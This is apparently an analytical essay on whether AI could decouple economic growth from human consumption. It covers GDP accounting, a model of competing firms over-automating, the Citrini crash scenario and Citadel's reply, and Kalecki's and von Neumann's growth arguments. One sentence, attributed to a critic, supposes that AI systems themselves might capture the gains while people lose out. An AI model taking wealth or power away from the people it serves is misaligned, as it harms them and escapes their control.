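# Wealth without human consumers and the economic case for keeping people in the loop

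## The argument and the terms it uses

The economic case for keeping people in the loop is that firms, owners and governments have had a practical incentive to do so, because they needed ordinary people's work, spending, taxes and consent. Artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken that dependence. If AI systems come to do most of the work, and firms find other buyers for what they make, output and wealth could keep growing while the share that goes to human consumption shrinks. Decoupling is a short name for that outcome.

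*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have served people fairly well because they needed people to function. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, a blog essay from July 2025, goes further and claims that, from first principles, an economy does not need human consumption.

### The premises

In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Firms, owners and governments keep people involved, at least in part, because they need people's work, spending, taxes or consent.
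2. AI may replace much or all of the work.
3. Firms can sell their output to other firms, to wealthy owners or to automated agents (software that can choose, order and pay without a person approving each step), so they need not rely on wage earners as customers.
4. Therefore the remaining economic reasons to keep people involved weaken.

The conclusion is fairly modest. It covers only economic reasons for keeping people in the loop, and those reasons can weaken without disappearing. A hospital might still employ nurses because the law requires it or because patients want them there. The argument also applies to the gradual change that *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* describes, which requires neither superintelligence nor the complete replacement of human workers.

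The argument depends mostly on its claim about buyers. The essay argues that companies cannot simply make up for lagging consumption indefinitely by investing more and selling to each other, because investment stops once it no longer earns a return. Returns have disappeared in the past, on this account, because only people could spread a productivity gain from one industry to the rest. The car, for example, made other industries more productive only because it moved people around. An AI that could innovate and carry its innovations into every field would remove this limit, and firms could then trade mainly with one another. This is a conjecture with no model or data behind it, and the essay's history of why booms end is only a few sentences long.

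Replacing workers removes the need for people's work, and finding other buyers removes the need for their spending, but a state may still need their taxes and consent. The conclusion therefore also requires that a state can raise its revenue from AI firms and their owners, and that it can keep order without the cooperation of most of its people. Kulveit and colleagues make the point about revenue when they suggest that states living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent their citizens.

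### Two senses of "in the loop", and two forms of decoupling

A human in the loop can be a person who still does the work, or one who checks it and decides. A business can easily have one without the other. In a warehouse where software determines which box the staff lift next, people do the work but decide almost nothing. In a trading firm where a program drafts every order and one manager approves them, a person decides, but hardly anyone else has a job.

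The economic reasons for keeping the two kinds of people also differ. Warehouse staff spend their wages, so anyone who worries about losing customers has some reason to want them employed. The manager's one salary adds almost nothing to sales, so the case for keeping her has to rest on something else, such as the mistakes she catches or the legal liability she carries.

Decoupling is weak if a few rich people remain the final buyers, and strong if no person is. Neither form requires total human consumption to fall. Suppose an economy produces 100 and people consume 68 of it. If output later reaches 400 and human consumption reaches 100, people consume almost 50% more than before, but their share of output falls from 68% to 25%. These totals don't show how consumption is distributed among people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but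 lose economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A weakly decoupled economy could leave most of its population in either condition.

### Whose reason it is

The claim that "the economy needs consumers" leaves open who needs them. It could be a single firm, all firms together, the owners, or the state.

A single firm compares its own costs with its own sales. A carmaker that replaces its workforce saves the whole wage bill and loses only its sales to those workers, a small fraction of the total. Firms as a group are in a different position, since the wages one firm pays become revenue for the others, but no one makes decisions for the group. Owners care about the return on their wealth and what they can eventually do with it, and many of them hold shares in hundreds of companies. A state needs revenue, order and often soldiers, and it can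 compel by law what firms and owners can get only by paying.

*Beyond AI Taking Jobs* repeats a quip that Walter Reuther, who led the American car workers' union, made to Henry Ford that robots do not buy cars. The quip has some force as a remark about employers in general, but much less as advice to Ford about his own factories, because most of Ford's customers earned their wages elsewhere. A reason that applies to all firms together, or to a state, does not necessarily apply to any one firm, and much of the disagreement over whether AI companies "need" human customers comes from confusing the two.

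### The circular flow and the GDP identity

Reuther's point draws on what economists call the circular flow. Firms pay households for their work, households spend the money on what firms make, and firms use that revenue to pay the next round of wages. Kulveit and colleagues say the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, has been around 60% in the United States for over a century.

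Households don't spend all their income. A toy economy with no government or foreign trade might produce 100 and pay out 60 in wages and 40 in profits. Workers spend all 60, while owners spend 15 and save 25. Someone other than a household must then buy the remaining 25 of output, most obviously firms that want new machines. If no firm wants any, unsold goods pile up and managers cut production. Suppose AI then takes most of the jobs, so that wages fall to 10 and profits rise to 90. If owners still spend 15, the output that needs another buyer grows from 25 to 75. The argument for decoupling requires that someone keep buying that 75 every year.

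National accountants sort the possible buyers with an identity:

$$Y = C + I + G + NX$$

Y is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a period. C is consumer spending. I is investment, which means spending on lasting productive assets such as machines, buildings and data centres, plus new housing and any change in stocks of unsold goods. Buying shares does not count, because it only transfers an existing asset. G is what governments buy, including their own investment. A state pension counts under C when the pensioner spends it, not under G. NX is exports minus imports. Imports are subtracted because the other components already contain them, as BEA's *Charting the Economy* (2026), a quarterly review from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, explains. A household that buys a foreign phone raises C by its price and lowers NX by the same amount. For the world as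 a whole NX is zero, so exports can rescue firms in one country but not in every country at once.

The four items on the right make up final demand, which is spending on goods that no firm uses up in making other goods for sale.

The identity always balances by construction. Statisticians count an unsold car as an addition to the carmaker's inventory, and therefore as investment, so the sum comes out right even in a slump. Nobody can therefore use the identity to prove that an economy without consumers would collapse, or that it would run well. It is useful for the narrower task of distinguishing purchases that can replace a household's from those that cannot.

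### Ore, steel and a car

A mine sells ore to a steelmaker for 30. The steelmaker sells steel to a carmaker for 60, and the carmaker sells a car to a household for 100.

| Firm | Sales | Cost of inputs | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Steelmaker | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Carmaker | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 190 | 90 | 100 |

Sales total 190, but GDP is 100. The ore and the steel are intermediate sales, meaning that the buying firm uses them up in its own production. The price of the car already includes them, so adding them again would count the ore three times and the steel twice. The price of the final good and the sum of what each firm contributed beyond its inputs both equal 100.

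Sales between firms can therefore grow without anyone producing more. Suppose the steelmaker splits into a smelter, which sells raw iron for 45, and a rolling mill, which turns the iron into the same steel and sells it for 60. Total sales rise to 235, but there is still one car and GDP is still 100. BEA publishes a measure called gross output that includes intermediate sales, and it can grow at a different rate from GDP. In the third quarter of 2025, real gross output grew at an annual rate of 3.2% while real GDP grew at 4.4%.

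If the last buyer is instead a delivery company that keeps the car for years as equipment, the 100 moves from C to I and GDP stays the same. A sale to a foreign buyer would count as an export, and a sale to a police force would count under G. In the accounts, a sale to a firm can replace a sale to a consumer only if the firm buys the item as an investment, so intermediate sales cannot do so, however large they grow. Exports and government purchases can also replace sales to consumers.

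*Beyond AI Taking Jobs* treats investment and intermediate goods alike when it claims that AI's own consumption, "currently classified as business investment or intermediate goods", could displace human consumption. In the GDP figures, only the investment part could do so. Servers that a company installs in its data centre count as investment, but computing time that a delivery company rents is an intermediate purchase, and its cost becomes part of the price that somebody else pays for a delivery. Even the company that installs servers presumably hopes to sell something later, and one year's accounts cannot show who will buy it.

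### How much of GDP people buy now

The essay's warning signs include corporate profits that grow through business-to-business revenue and a fall in household consumption as a share of GDP. The example of the split steelmaker is a reason to prefer the consumption share as a warning sign.

Consumer spending makes up a large share of US GDP, and the latest figures show little change in that share. It was 68.2% in September 2025, compared with 68.3% a year earlier and a long-run average of 64.4%, according to YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures*, which draws on BEA data. By the end of 2025, American consumers were spending at a rate of about $21.4 trillion a year, according to *Personal Consumption Expenditures* from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Private investment was 17.7% of GDP in 2025, down slightly from 18.0% in 2024, according to FRED's *Shares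 of gross domestic product*. In FRED's quarterly series, it was 17.4% in the third quarter of 2025, which leaves about 14% for government purchases minus the trade deficit. Consumer spending is therefore roughly four times private investment.

Investment has led growth since then. Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q1 2026 GDP Third Estimate* (2026) attributes 1.35 percentage points of that quarter's 2.1% annualised growth to investment and only 0.37 to consumption. Investment also comes first among the contributors to the 4.3% growth rate in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), ahead of consumer and government spending. These figures are consistent with decoupling, but also with an ordinary investment boom, and a few quarters of such growth do little to change the four-to-one ratio.

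The consumption share of GDP can also change substantially. Kulveit and colleagues call it fairly stable at around 70%, which is about right for recent decades, but the annual series at FRED, which begins in 1929, varies much more. Consumption was 81.8% of GDP in 1932, 62.7% in 1941 and less than 54% in 1942. The peak came at the bottom of the Depression, when investment had collapsed and households were far from prosperous. The share fell during war production, when the government took over as the buyer. A large economy can therefore turn sharply away from household consumption within a few years if another buyer has enough money, though in 1942 that buyer was a state that needed its people as workers and soldiers.

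The share also doesn't show who consumes. A billionaire's yacht and a nurse's groceries both count toward C, so if ordinary workers' incomes fell and the very rich spent more to match, the share would not change.

### The three replies

Critics of the argument have three main replies. The consumer demand reply is that firms need customers, and people without wages cannot buy what firms sell. The tax revenue reply is that governments rely largely on taxing what people earn and spend, so they have their own reason to keep people earning and spending. The political stability reply is that a state needs its people's cooperation to govern, and risks unrest if it lets most of them lose their livelihoods.

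## Lost wages and lost customers

Critics who argue that firms need customers often tell the story of Reuther's visit to a Ford plant. His host jokes that the machines will never pay union dues, and Reuther replies that they will never buy cars. In the familiar version, the host is Henry Ford II. Rutger Bregman told it that way in the Washington Post in December 2013, setting the visit in the 1960s, and a mailing-list post, *Quote in the News*, reproduces the passage. A 1950s version in Time magazine identifies the host only as "a Ford executive" at the company's engine plant in Cleveland, and already called the story one of automation's "most widely told legends". According to the website Quote Investigator, which the mailing-list post cites, Reuther did claim to have had such an exchange. He may well have made the remark, but little evidence connects it to Henry Ford II.

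Reuther's public position is better documented. Time's *AUTOMATION* reported that he told a committee of Congress about an engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once taken 117. He warned of mass unemployment unless the government planned ahead. *American Notebook The CIO Faces Automation*, an article about the unions' response, quotes him on a programme to secure "a stabilized reservoir of purchasing power". He was worried about spending across the whole economy. The company that ran the engine line saved 76 wages and lost at most the sales of its cars to 76 households.

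### A model of competing firms

An economic model published in March 2026 is a precise version of Reuther's point. In the model, several identical firms sell to the same customers, some of whom are the firms' own workers. Each firm decides what share of its tasks to give to AI, knowing that laid-off workers will spend less.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage for a task that a person does | 1 |
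| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
| s = w − c | The firm's saving per automated task | 0.7 |
| η | Share of the lost wage that a laid-off worker recovers, from a new job or from benefits | 0.3 |
| λ | Share of workers' income that they spend on this sector's products | 0.5 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Spending that the sector loses per automated task | 0.35 |
| N | Number of firms | 7 |
| k | How steeply the cost of fitting AI into the business rises | 1 |

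Suppose a firm automates one more task and saves 0.7. The worker loses a wage of 1, recovers 0.3 and ends up 0.7 poorer. Workers spend half their income in the sector, so the sector loses 0.35 (ℓ) in sales. The seven firms (N) share the sector's revenue equally, so the firm that laid off the worker loses only ℓ/N, or 0.05, and its six rivals lose the other 0.30 in total. Economists call this a demand externality because the loss falls mostly on firms that had no part in the decision.

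Fitting AI into the business also costs something, and the cost rises as the firm moves from easy tasks to awkward ones. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, the next one costs kα to integrate. A firm acting alone stops when that cost has used up its gain:

$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k} = \frac{0.7 - 0.05}{1} = 0.65$$

Firms that decided together would count the whole of the lost spending:

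$$\alpha_{\text{together}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k} = \frac{0.7 - 0.35}{1} = 0.35$$

Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks, although each of the seven would earn 0.045 more per task if they all stopped at 35%. Workers lose considerably more than the firms do, as their income, including whatever laid-off workers recover, is 0.755 per task at 35% automation but 0.545 at 65%.

These losses are relative to what the firms could have achieved by cooperating. At 65%, the firms in this example still earn slightly more than if none of them had automated anything. They can earn less if AI saves them less than it costs the sector in sales. Suppose AI costs 0.8 per task and takes no effort to integrate. Each firm automates everything because the saving of 0.2 per task exceeds the 0.05 it loses in sales. All of them end up 0.15 per task worse off than if none had automated.

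The size of the gap depends on how many firms share the market. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales and would automate exactly 35%. With 70 firms instead of seven, each would automate 69.5%. The model therefore predicts that excess automation will be greatest in fragmented industries such as customer support, where thousands of companies are replacing staff at once, and lower among dominant technology companies.

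Firms' joint reason to limit automation is also weaker than the slogan about robots and cars suggests. Even firms that cooperate automate 35% of the work. If the price of AI fell from 0.3 to zero, they would automate 65%, and firms acting separately would automate 95%. The gap between the two would stay at 30 percentage points, but the share of work that cooperating firms would leave to people would fall from 65% to 35%. If AI still cost 0.3 but took no effort to integrate, cooperating firms would automate everything, because automating each task would save them 0.7 and cost them only 0.35 in sales. The argument from consumer demand is therefore strongest when AI is only a little cheaper than people.

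### Why foresight does not help

It is tempting to think that firms would stop once they understood the danger. In the model they understand it from the start. With the example's numbers, a firm's profit per task is

$$\text{profit} = B + 0.65\,\alpha - 0.5\,\alpha^2 - 0.05\,R$$

where B is what the firm would earn if nobody automated, α is the share of tasks that it automates itself, and R is the sum of the shares that its six rivals automate. The last term is the damage that its rivals do to it. That damage can be large, but it is the same whatever the firm itself decides, so it has no bearing on the firm's best choice.

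Suppose one of the seven firms heeds the warning and cuts back from 65% to 35% by itself. Its profit falls by 0.045 per task. Its six rivals gain 0.015 each, or 0.09 altogether, because its workers now have more to spend. The rivals' combined gain is twice what the firm loses, but the firm receives none of it, so any director who proposed the cut would be asking shareholders to subsidise their competitors.

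An agreement to automate less has the same problem. If six of the seven firms formed a bloc that maximised their combined profit, they would automate 40% of their work while the outsider stayed at 65%. Any member could then raise its profit by about 0.03 per task by quietly returning to 65%. Rivals can't easily see how much of its work a company has automated, and it is hard to make a company reverse automation once it has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its systems. The agreement is therefore unlikely to last if nobody can enforce it.

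### Basic income, a profits tax and a tax on automation

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they have a job. In the model, it adds a fixed sum to the sector's sales, and each firm receives one-seventh of that sum regardless of how many people it employs. The payment raises B, the profit a firm would earn without automation, but doesn't change the choice between a worker and a machine, so firms still automate 65% of tasks.

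This is a weaker objection to basic income than it may sound. A basic income would still address the worry that firms will run out of customers, though it wouldn't give those customers jobs. The result also depends on the payment going to everyone. Wage insurance, which pays only people who have lost work, raises η and reduces the lost spending. If laid-off workers recovered 60% of their wages instead of 30%, the gap between separate and joint decisions would shrink from 30 points to about 17, mainly because the jointly best automation rate would rise to 50%. Firms acting separately would automate slightly more than before, about 67%.

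A tax on profits fails for a simpler reason. The same level of automation maximizes a firm's profit whether the firm keeps all of it or 75%. The tax itself therefore gives firms no reason to keep workers, although the government can put the revenue to good use, and spending it on wage insurance will change the automation rate a little.

Giving workers shares would reduce automation modestly. Even if every firm distributed all its profits to workers, the automation rate would fall only from 65% to about 61%, because workers spend half of that income outside the sector and most of the rest at other firms. A firm would not do this voluntarily, because it would get back about 0.07 in sales for each unit of profit it gave away.

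Falling wages may slow automation, because unemployed people compete for the remaining jobs and make labour cheaper. If the wage fell steadily from 1 with no automation to 0.5 with full automation, firms would automate 44% of tasks if they decided separately and 26% if they decided together. The falling wage narrows this gap by cutting the pay of everyone who still has a job, so it does little to protect consumer demand.

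The policy that does close the gap is a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals:

$$\tau = \ell\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) = 0.35 \times \frac{6}{7} = 0.30$$

With this tax, the firm's gain from automating the first task falls from 0.65 to 0.35, and the firm stops automating at 35% of tasks. If the government returns the revenue to firms in equal lump sums, they earn as much profit as they would by cooperating. The government could instead spend the money on retraining, which would raise η and reduce the tax needed later.

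Outside the model, a tax authority would have to decide what counts as an automated task. That is easy when a call centre replaces a hundred agents with software, but much harder when a law firm uses AI to draft contracts and hires fewer trainees. Companies could also move the work abroad. These are serious problems for the tax as a policy, but they don't restore a firm's own incentive to limit automation.

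### What happens when owners spend their profits

All these results assume that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. When workers lose wages, the sector therefore loses the spending those wages paid for, even though much of the money has gone to someone else. This assumption matters more than any other for whether wealth depends on ordinary consumers, and an extension of the model relaxes it by letting owners spend a share h of their profits on the sector's products.

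Begin with the case in which AI takes no effort to integrate. Automating a task removes 0.35 of workers' spending and adds 0.7 to profits. If owners spend half of that 0.7, they replace the lost 0.35 exactly. Total demand in the sector then stops falling as automation increases. In general it stops falling once

$$h = \frac{\ell}{s}$$

which is one half in this example. Above that point, automation increases total spending. If ℓ is larger than s, owners would have to spend more than the entire saving, so their spending can't fill the hole.

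That result is about the level of demand. Whether firms automate more than they would jointly choose is a different matter. Without integration costs, firms in this example automate everything whether they decide alone or together, so there is no gap to close. Once integration costs return, there is a gap, and owners' spending closes it slowly:

| Share of profits that owners spend in the sector | Firms alone | Firms together |
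|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 35% |
| 50% | 61% | 35% |
| 90% | 48% | 35% |
| Approaching 100% | Approaching 35% | 35% |

The one-half threshold does not carry over because integration costs reduce the profit owners can spend. When a firm has already automated 61% of its tasks, automating the next one saves 0.7 but costs 0.61 to integrate, so it adds only about 0.09 to profits. Owners who spend half of that put less than 0.05 back into the sector, while workers spend 0.35 less.

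The level of demand is probably the more important of the two for the argument about decoupling. If rich owners spend enough, the sector keeps its sales with far fewer workers, and the remaining problem is efficiency among firms. That much spending is doubtful, since wealthy people tend to save a large part of their income.

### How much the model leaves out

The model covers a single sector, so it leaves out some spending that would strengthen its result and some that would weaken it. Workers in the example spend half their income in other sectors, and the model ignores the sales those sectors lose. If workers spent everything in the sector, as they more or less do when the "sector" is the whole economy, ℓ would rise to 0.7 and equal the saving. Firms acting together would then automate nothing. But the model also ignores where the money that firms pay for AI goes. In a whole economy, that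 0.3 per task is revenue for AI companies, which pay for chips, electricity, buildings and some staff. Much of the money spent on integration would likewise go to engineers and consultants. A model that followed all this money could find a stronger or weaker case against automation.

The model also has only one period, so it leaves out investment, the other obvious replacement for household spending, and the time people need to find new work. If laid-off workers eventually moved into better-paid jobs, η would exceed one, automation would increase spending, and firms would automate too little. Technological change has often led to better-paid jobs in the long run, but workers who lost their jobs in past layoffs suffered large and lasting cuts in earnings. Building data centres is creating some well-paid work, though hardly for the people who lose their jobs to automation.

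Finally, the model measures how much money people spend, but not how much that money buys. If AI also produces more per task than a person does, each firm has an extra motive to automate, because it can take market share from its rivals. When every firm does this, their gains cancel out and the gap widens. But prices also fall, so each unit of spending buys more. A worker whose pay falls by a fifth while prices fall by a third is better off, yet the model would count the pay cut as a loss of demand.

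### The Citrini scenario

The model describes a permanent inefficiency, not a crash. For a crash scenario, people turned to *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, which the investment research publisher CitriniResearch released on 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, by which time American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. The piece opens with a warning that it is "a scenario, not a prediction".

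In this scenario, AI works well enough that companies lay off office workers, profits rise, and the money goes into more AI. Laid-off workers spend less, which hurts companies that sell to consumers, and those companies then cut more staff to protect their margins. An ordinary recession eventually corrects itself, as when builders stop building, interest rates fall, and building starts again. Here, AI keeps getting better and cheaper regardless of demand, so the cycle has no natural end. CitriniResearch coined the term "Ghost GDP" for the resulting output, which the national accounts record but which "never circulates through the real economy".

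Two details make the spiral more plausible. First, office workers in the scenario account for half of employment but about three quarters of discretionary spending, so their job losses reduce sales disproportionately. Second, a product manager who made $180,000 a year becomes an Uber driver making $45,000, and people like her push down pay for existing drivers. Much of this lost income wouldn't show up in the unemployment rate, because these workers still have jobs.

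The scenario also explains why companies might keep buying AI during a slump. A company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen. This seems right for one company's budget, but CitriniResearch writes elsewhere as though every dollar saved on staff went into AI. In this example, only $15 million of the $30 million cut from the payroll goes to AI suppliers, and the other $15 million becomes higher profits or lower prices. Whether demand collapses depends largely on what the recipients of both sums do with them.

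### The reply from the GDP identity

The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) replied that, under national accounting, if AI raises output, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise to match it. A collapse in total demand while productivity surges and measured output grows would violate the GDP identity.

This is a good objection to the phrase "Ghost GDP", since spending must match whatever the economy produces, and firms do not pile up unsold goods for years. But the accounting identity also holds in a slump, so it can't show that output won't fall. If households stop buying and no other buyers replace them, firms cut output until it matches the lower spending. The identity therefore allows a scenario in which AI raises what the economy could produce while actual output falls.

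Citadel Securities has other arguments besides the identity. Its analysts argue that a lasting slump would require adoption to accelerate, AI to replace nearly all labour, governments to do nothing, investment to absorb very little of the profits, and computing power to expand without limit. They think unlimited growth in computing power is especially unlikely. Replacing office work on a large scale would take far more computing power than is now in use, so the price of computing would rise, and people would again be cheaper for some tasks. They add that owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but still spend some of it.

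The list is somewhat too demanding. A severe recession doesn't need nearly all workers to lose their jobs, and the investment boom could end for reasons unrelated to households. Its emphasis on investment and government is sound, but it weakens the hope that the need for customers will protect people. If Citadel Securities is right and investment makes up for lost household spending, the economy would avoid the crash through decoupling, with output staying high while household spending becomes a smaller part of it.

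Both pieces come from market participants. CitriniResearch writes for investors. Citadel Securities trades with them and attaches a notice that its material is not investment research. Neither piece includes a model for checking how much spending has to fall before firms cut production.

### Prices and government money

Another critic accepted the scenario's layoffs but disputed that they would cause a slump, mainly because he expected prices to fall. A company that replaces $100 of labour with $70 of AI will not pay $70 for long, because the cost of AI falls quickly, perhaps to $7 and then to 70 cents. Competition should make companies pass most of those savings on to customers. Consumers also keep the money they would have spent on the commissions and subscription fees that AI agents eliminate in the scenario. He guessed that unemployment of 10% might reduce nominal wages by 10% to 20%,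 which falling prices could plausibly offset.

This argument is quite persuasive for the average worker. It's less so for the product manager turned driver, whose pay has fallen by 75%. The prices of everything she buys would also have to fall by 75% to leave her where she was, and AI does not make land or electricity four times cheaper. Her mortgage also stays the same in dollars. Falling prices raise the real value of existing debts, which is how layoffs lead to a financial crisis in the scenario.

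The critic answered that the government can create money and send it to households. During the Covid pandemic, such payments added to demand while production was shrinking, which eventually raised prices. In an AI boom, production would be growing, so there would be more goods for the new money to buy. He concluded that the slump is easy to prevent if ordinary people still control the government, and that if they don't, they have bigger problems than a shortage of demand. He also allowed that AI systems themselves might capture the gains, so that people as a group lose even though the economy grows.

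I find this a stronger reason than the identity to doubt the crash, but it means that what protects people's income is their ability to vote for it. Firms' need for customers plays little part.

### Jobs and spending so far

The figures available in early 2026 showed little sign of a spiral. Citadel Securities cited unemployment of 4.28%, an 11% rise in job postings for software engineers over a year, and more construction hiring because of data centres. In surveys, the frequency with which people used generative AI at work was fairly stable, whereas rapid replacement of workers would presumably have shown up as a jump in daily use. Investment in AI was running at about $650 billion, or 2% of GDP.

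These numbers show little more than that a collapse had not already begun. Job postings don't always lead to hires, and the overall unemployment rate is a poor measure of how young workers are doing because they are a small part of the labour force. It may also barely rise when a company stops hiring graduates, since nobody is laid off and the graduates may take worse jobs elsewhere. Detecting early effects would require employment figures by age and occupation.

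Household spending as a share of American GDP barely moved in the year to September 2025. The long-run labour share of around 60% is only a baseline for judging later changes. A fall in the labour share would be an earlier warning than a fall in consumption, because households can keep up their spending for a while by saving less or borrowing.

The layoff model suggests a more specific test, which is whether profits fall across an industry while its firms replace large numbers of workers with AI. Cutting costs normally raises profits, so lost customers would be a plausible explanation for a fall, though a price war would have much the same effect. AI has not yet displaced enough workers for this test.

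### Who could act on the joint reason

The consumer demand reply gives firms as a group, but no single firm, a reason to keep paying people, so someone would have to act for the group. Large investors might, since many own shares in hundreds of competing companies, and a single owner of all seven firms in the example would choose 35%. But shareholders rarely decide which tasks a company automates, and an agreement among rivals to limit automation might well break competition law. That leaves the state, which can tax automation without any firm's consent.

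Even firms' joint reason to limit automation is only a reason to keep people paid. If benefits replaced a laid-off worker's full wage, the sector would lose no sales, and firms in the example would automate 70% of their tasks whether they decided alone or together.

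## Firms selling to other firms

The layoff model leaves out investment. If firms bought enough machines and buildings from one another, they could do without much of what wage earners now spend. But they would have to keep buying every year, and someone would have to keep believing the machines were worth having.

### Most sales between firms depend on a later sale

US figures don't support the argument, sometimes made, that consumers already hardly matter because most sales are between firms. Private industries had sales at an annual rate of $50.1 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry* (2026). They used up $21.0 trillion of purchased goods and services, or about 42% of sales, according to its *Intermediate Inputs by Industry* (2026). The comparison is slightly loose because the purchases include imports. Adding the equipment,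 software and buildings that firms buy as investment would bring their purchases to roughly half of sales.

The share has also hardly changed from 41.7% a year earlier, so firms are not yet shifting their sales from final customers to other firms.

Even a much higher share would prove little. BEA's *Gross Output by Industry* (2025) describes business-to-business spending as what it takes to produce goods and services and deliver them to final consumers. Economists call the demand for such inputs derived demand, because it exists only as long as someone wants what the inputs help to make. In the example of the ore, the steel and the car, if a household cancels its order, the carmaker loses a sale of 100 and no longer needs 60 of steel, and the steelmaker no longer needs 30 of ore. The cancelled order removes 190 of sales in total.

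The mine in that example sells only to a steelmaker, but it loses all its revenue when the household changes its mind. On the 2026 figures, American private industries bought about 72 cents' worth of inputs from other firms for each dollar of value they added. Most of those purchases would disappear if the final sales behind them did. Investment is different, because a firm can buy a machine this year without anyone buying the machine's output this year.

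### Kalecki's profit equation

Michał Kalecki, a Polish economist who developed a theory of demand at about the same time as John Maynard Keynes, worked out what investment does to profits. Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, considers an economy with no government and no foreign trade, whose workers spend everything they earn. National income Y consists of wages W and profits P. The same total must equal what people and firms buy, which is workers' consumption, owners' consumption and investment:

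$$W + P = C_{\text{workers}} + C_{\text{owners}} + I$$

Workers' consumption equals wages, so the two cancel:

$$P = I + C_{\text{owners}}$$

Profits equal investment plus owners' consumption. The equation does not establish which side determines the other, a question Kalecki calls crucial. He argues that investment and consumption determine profits, because owners can choose in advance how much to invest and consume but not how much they will sell or earn. Construction projects take time, so past decisions largely fix this year's investment, and profits have to adjust to it.

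Kalecki argues in *Selected Essays on the Dynamics of the Capitalist Economy 1933-70* (1971) that owners as a group gain exactly as much as they invest or consume. A single owner who buys a yacht has less money afterwards, but the boatyard and its suppliers have more, and in a closed economy the money has nowhere else to go.

In the earlier toy economy, workers earn and spend 60, while owners consume 15 and invest 25. AI then reduces wages to 10.

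| | Wages | Owners' consumption and investment | Profits | National income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layoffs | 60 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| After the layoffs, if owners buy the same amount | 10 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| After the layoffs, if owners buy more | 10 | 90 | 90 | 100 |

Firms save 50 in wages and lose 50 in sales, so total profits stay at 40 and income falls from 100 to 50. The layoffs raise profits only if owners spend or invest more. To keep income at 100, owners would have to buy 90. If their consumption stayed at 15, they would have to triple investment from 25 to 75.

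Kalecki saw something like this in the Depression. Employers in many countries cut wages in 1931 and 1932, and by his account prices fell quickly while production did not rise. One employer could gain by paying less, but when all of them did it, falling prices cancelled the gain.

The equation implies that mass layoffs won't automatically enrich owners, but it also weakens the consumer demand reply. If firms raised wages from 10 back to 60, profits would still be 40, because workers' spending only returns to firms what firms paid them. Owners as a group therefore have to buy the output left after workers have spent their wages, if it is to be sold.

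In real economies, profits also have other sources. In Kalecki's more general version, profits after tax equal investment plus owners' consumption, the government's deficit and the trade surplus, minus what workers save. A government that borrows to pay benefits can support profits while wages fall. Laid-off workers also support profits for a while by spending their savings.

Extra spending raises output only while firms have spare capacity. If the industries that make consumer goods are already producing all they can, higher investment pushes up the prices of those goods and reduces what wages can buy. A large enough investment boom could therefore reduce human consumption even if nobody lost a job.

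### An economy of machines

Kalecki's equation covers a single short period. Over many years, investment adds to the stock of machines, and the extra machines need a use, which could be making more machines.

Suppose each machine produces 0.3 machines' worth of output a year, with no human work, and 5% of machines wear out. The output can be new machines or things for people to consume. If people consume a share c of it, the stock of machines grows at the rate

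$$g = 0.3\,(1 - c) - 0.05$$

| Share of output that people consume | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 83% | 0% |
| 70% | 4% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 0% | 25% |

Low consumption does not stop this economy from growing. It makes growth faster, because every unit that people don't consume becomes another machine.

Taking a smaller share of output may not even leave people with less in the long run. In an economy that starts with 100 machines, people consume 21 in the first year if they take 70% of output, and 3 if they take 10%. But the economy with the smaller consumption share grows so much faster that its consumption overtakes the other's after about 12 years. After 20 years it is about 160, compared with 46. People would still get only 10% of output, and the calculation is the same whether a billion people divide that amount or ten do.

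The mathematician John von Neumann built the general version of this model in the 1930s, with any number of goods and any number of ways to make them. Workers appear in it much as machines do, receiving only the necessities that keep them working, and all other output goes back into production. Von Neumann showed that such an economy has a maximum rate at which all its goods can grow together, and that this rate equals the interest rate. In the version with only one kind of machine, both rates are 25%, which is 30% output minus 5% wear.

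His result shows that growth without consumption beyond necessities is logically consistent. His model assumes that owners reinvest everything, so it does not explain why they would want to. It also assumes that the economy never runs short of anything it can't make. In the past, labour was the most obvious limit, because a factory with twice the machines and the same staff did not produce twice as much. AI that could do the staff's work would remove that limit, but land, minerals and energy would still be limited, and firms might run out of good uses for another machine. If output per machine fell from 0.3 to 0.05, growth would stop even if nobody consumed anything.

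### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, published nearly the same claim in Russian in 1894, before von Neumann was born, and developed it in two German books in 1901 and 1905. He started from Karl Marx's tables of how the industries making production goods and those making consumer goods buy from each other. He concluded that total demand could grow while total consumption fell, as long as industries expanded in the right proportions. A worker who loses a job to a machine buys less food, but the machine needs fuel, lubricant and eventually a replacement.

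Tugan-Baranovsky took the argument to its extreme in a passage that Bukharin (1925) quotes in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* in order to ridicule it. In it, machines have replaced every worker except one, who keeps them all running. The working class has disappeared, but industry still sells everything it makes. If owners also choose to consume less, mines and ironworks can use their coal and iron to build still larger mines and ironworks until the minerals run out. Tugan-Baranovsky admitted that this might sound like "utter nonsense" but insisted that it was true.

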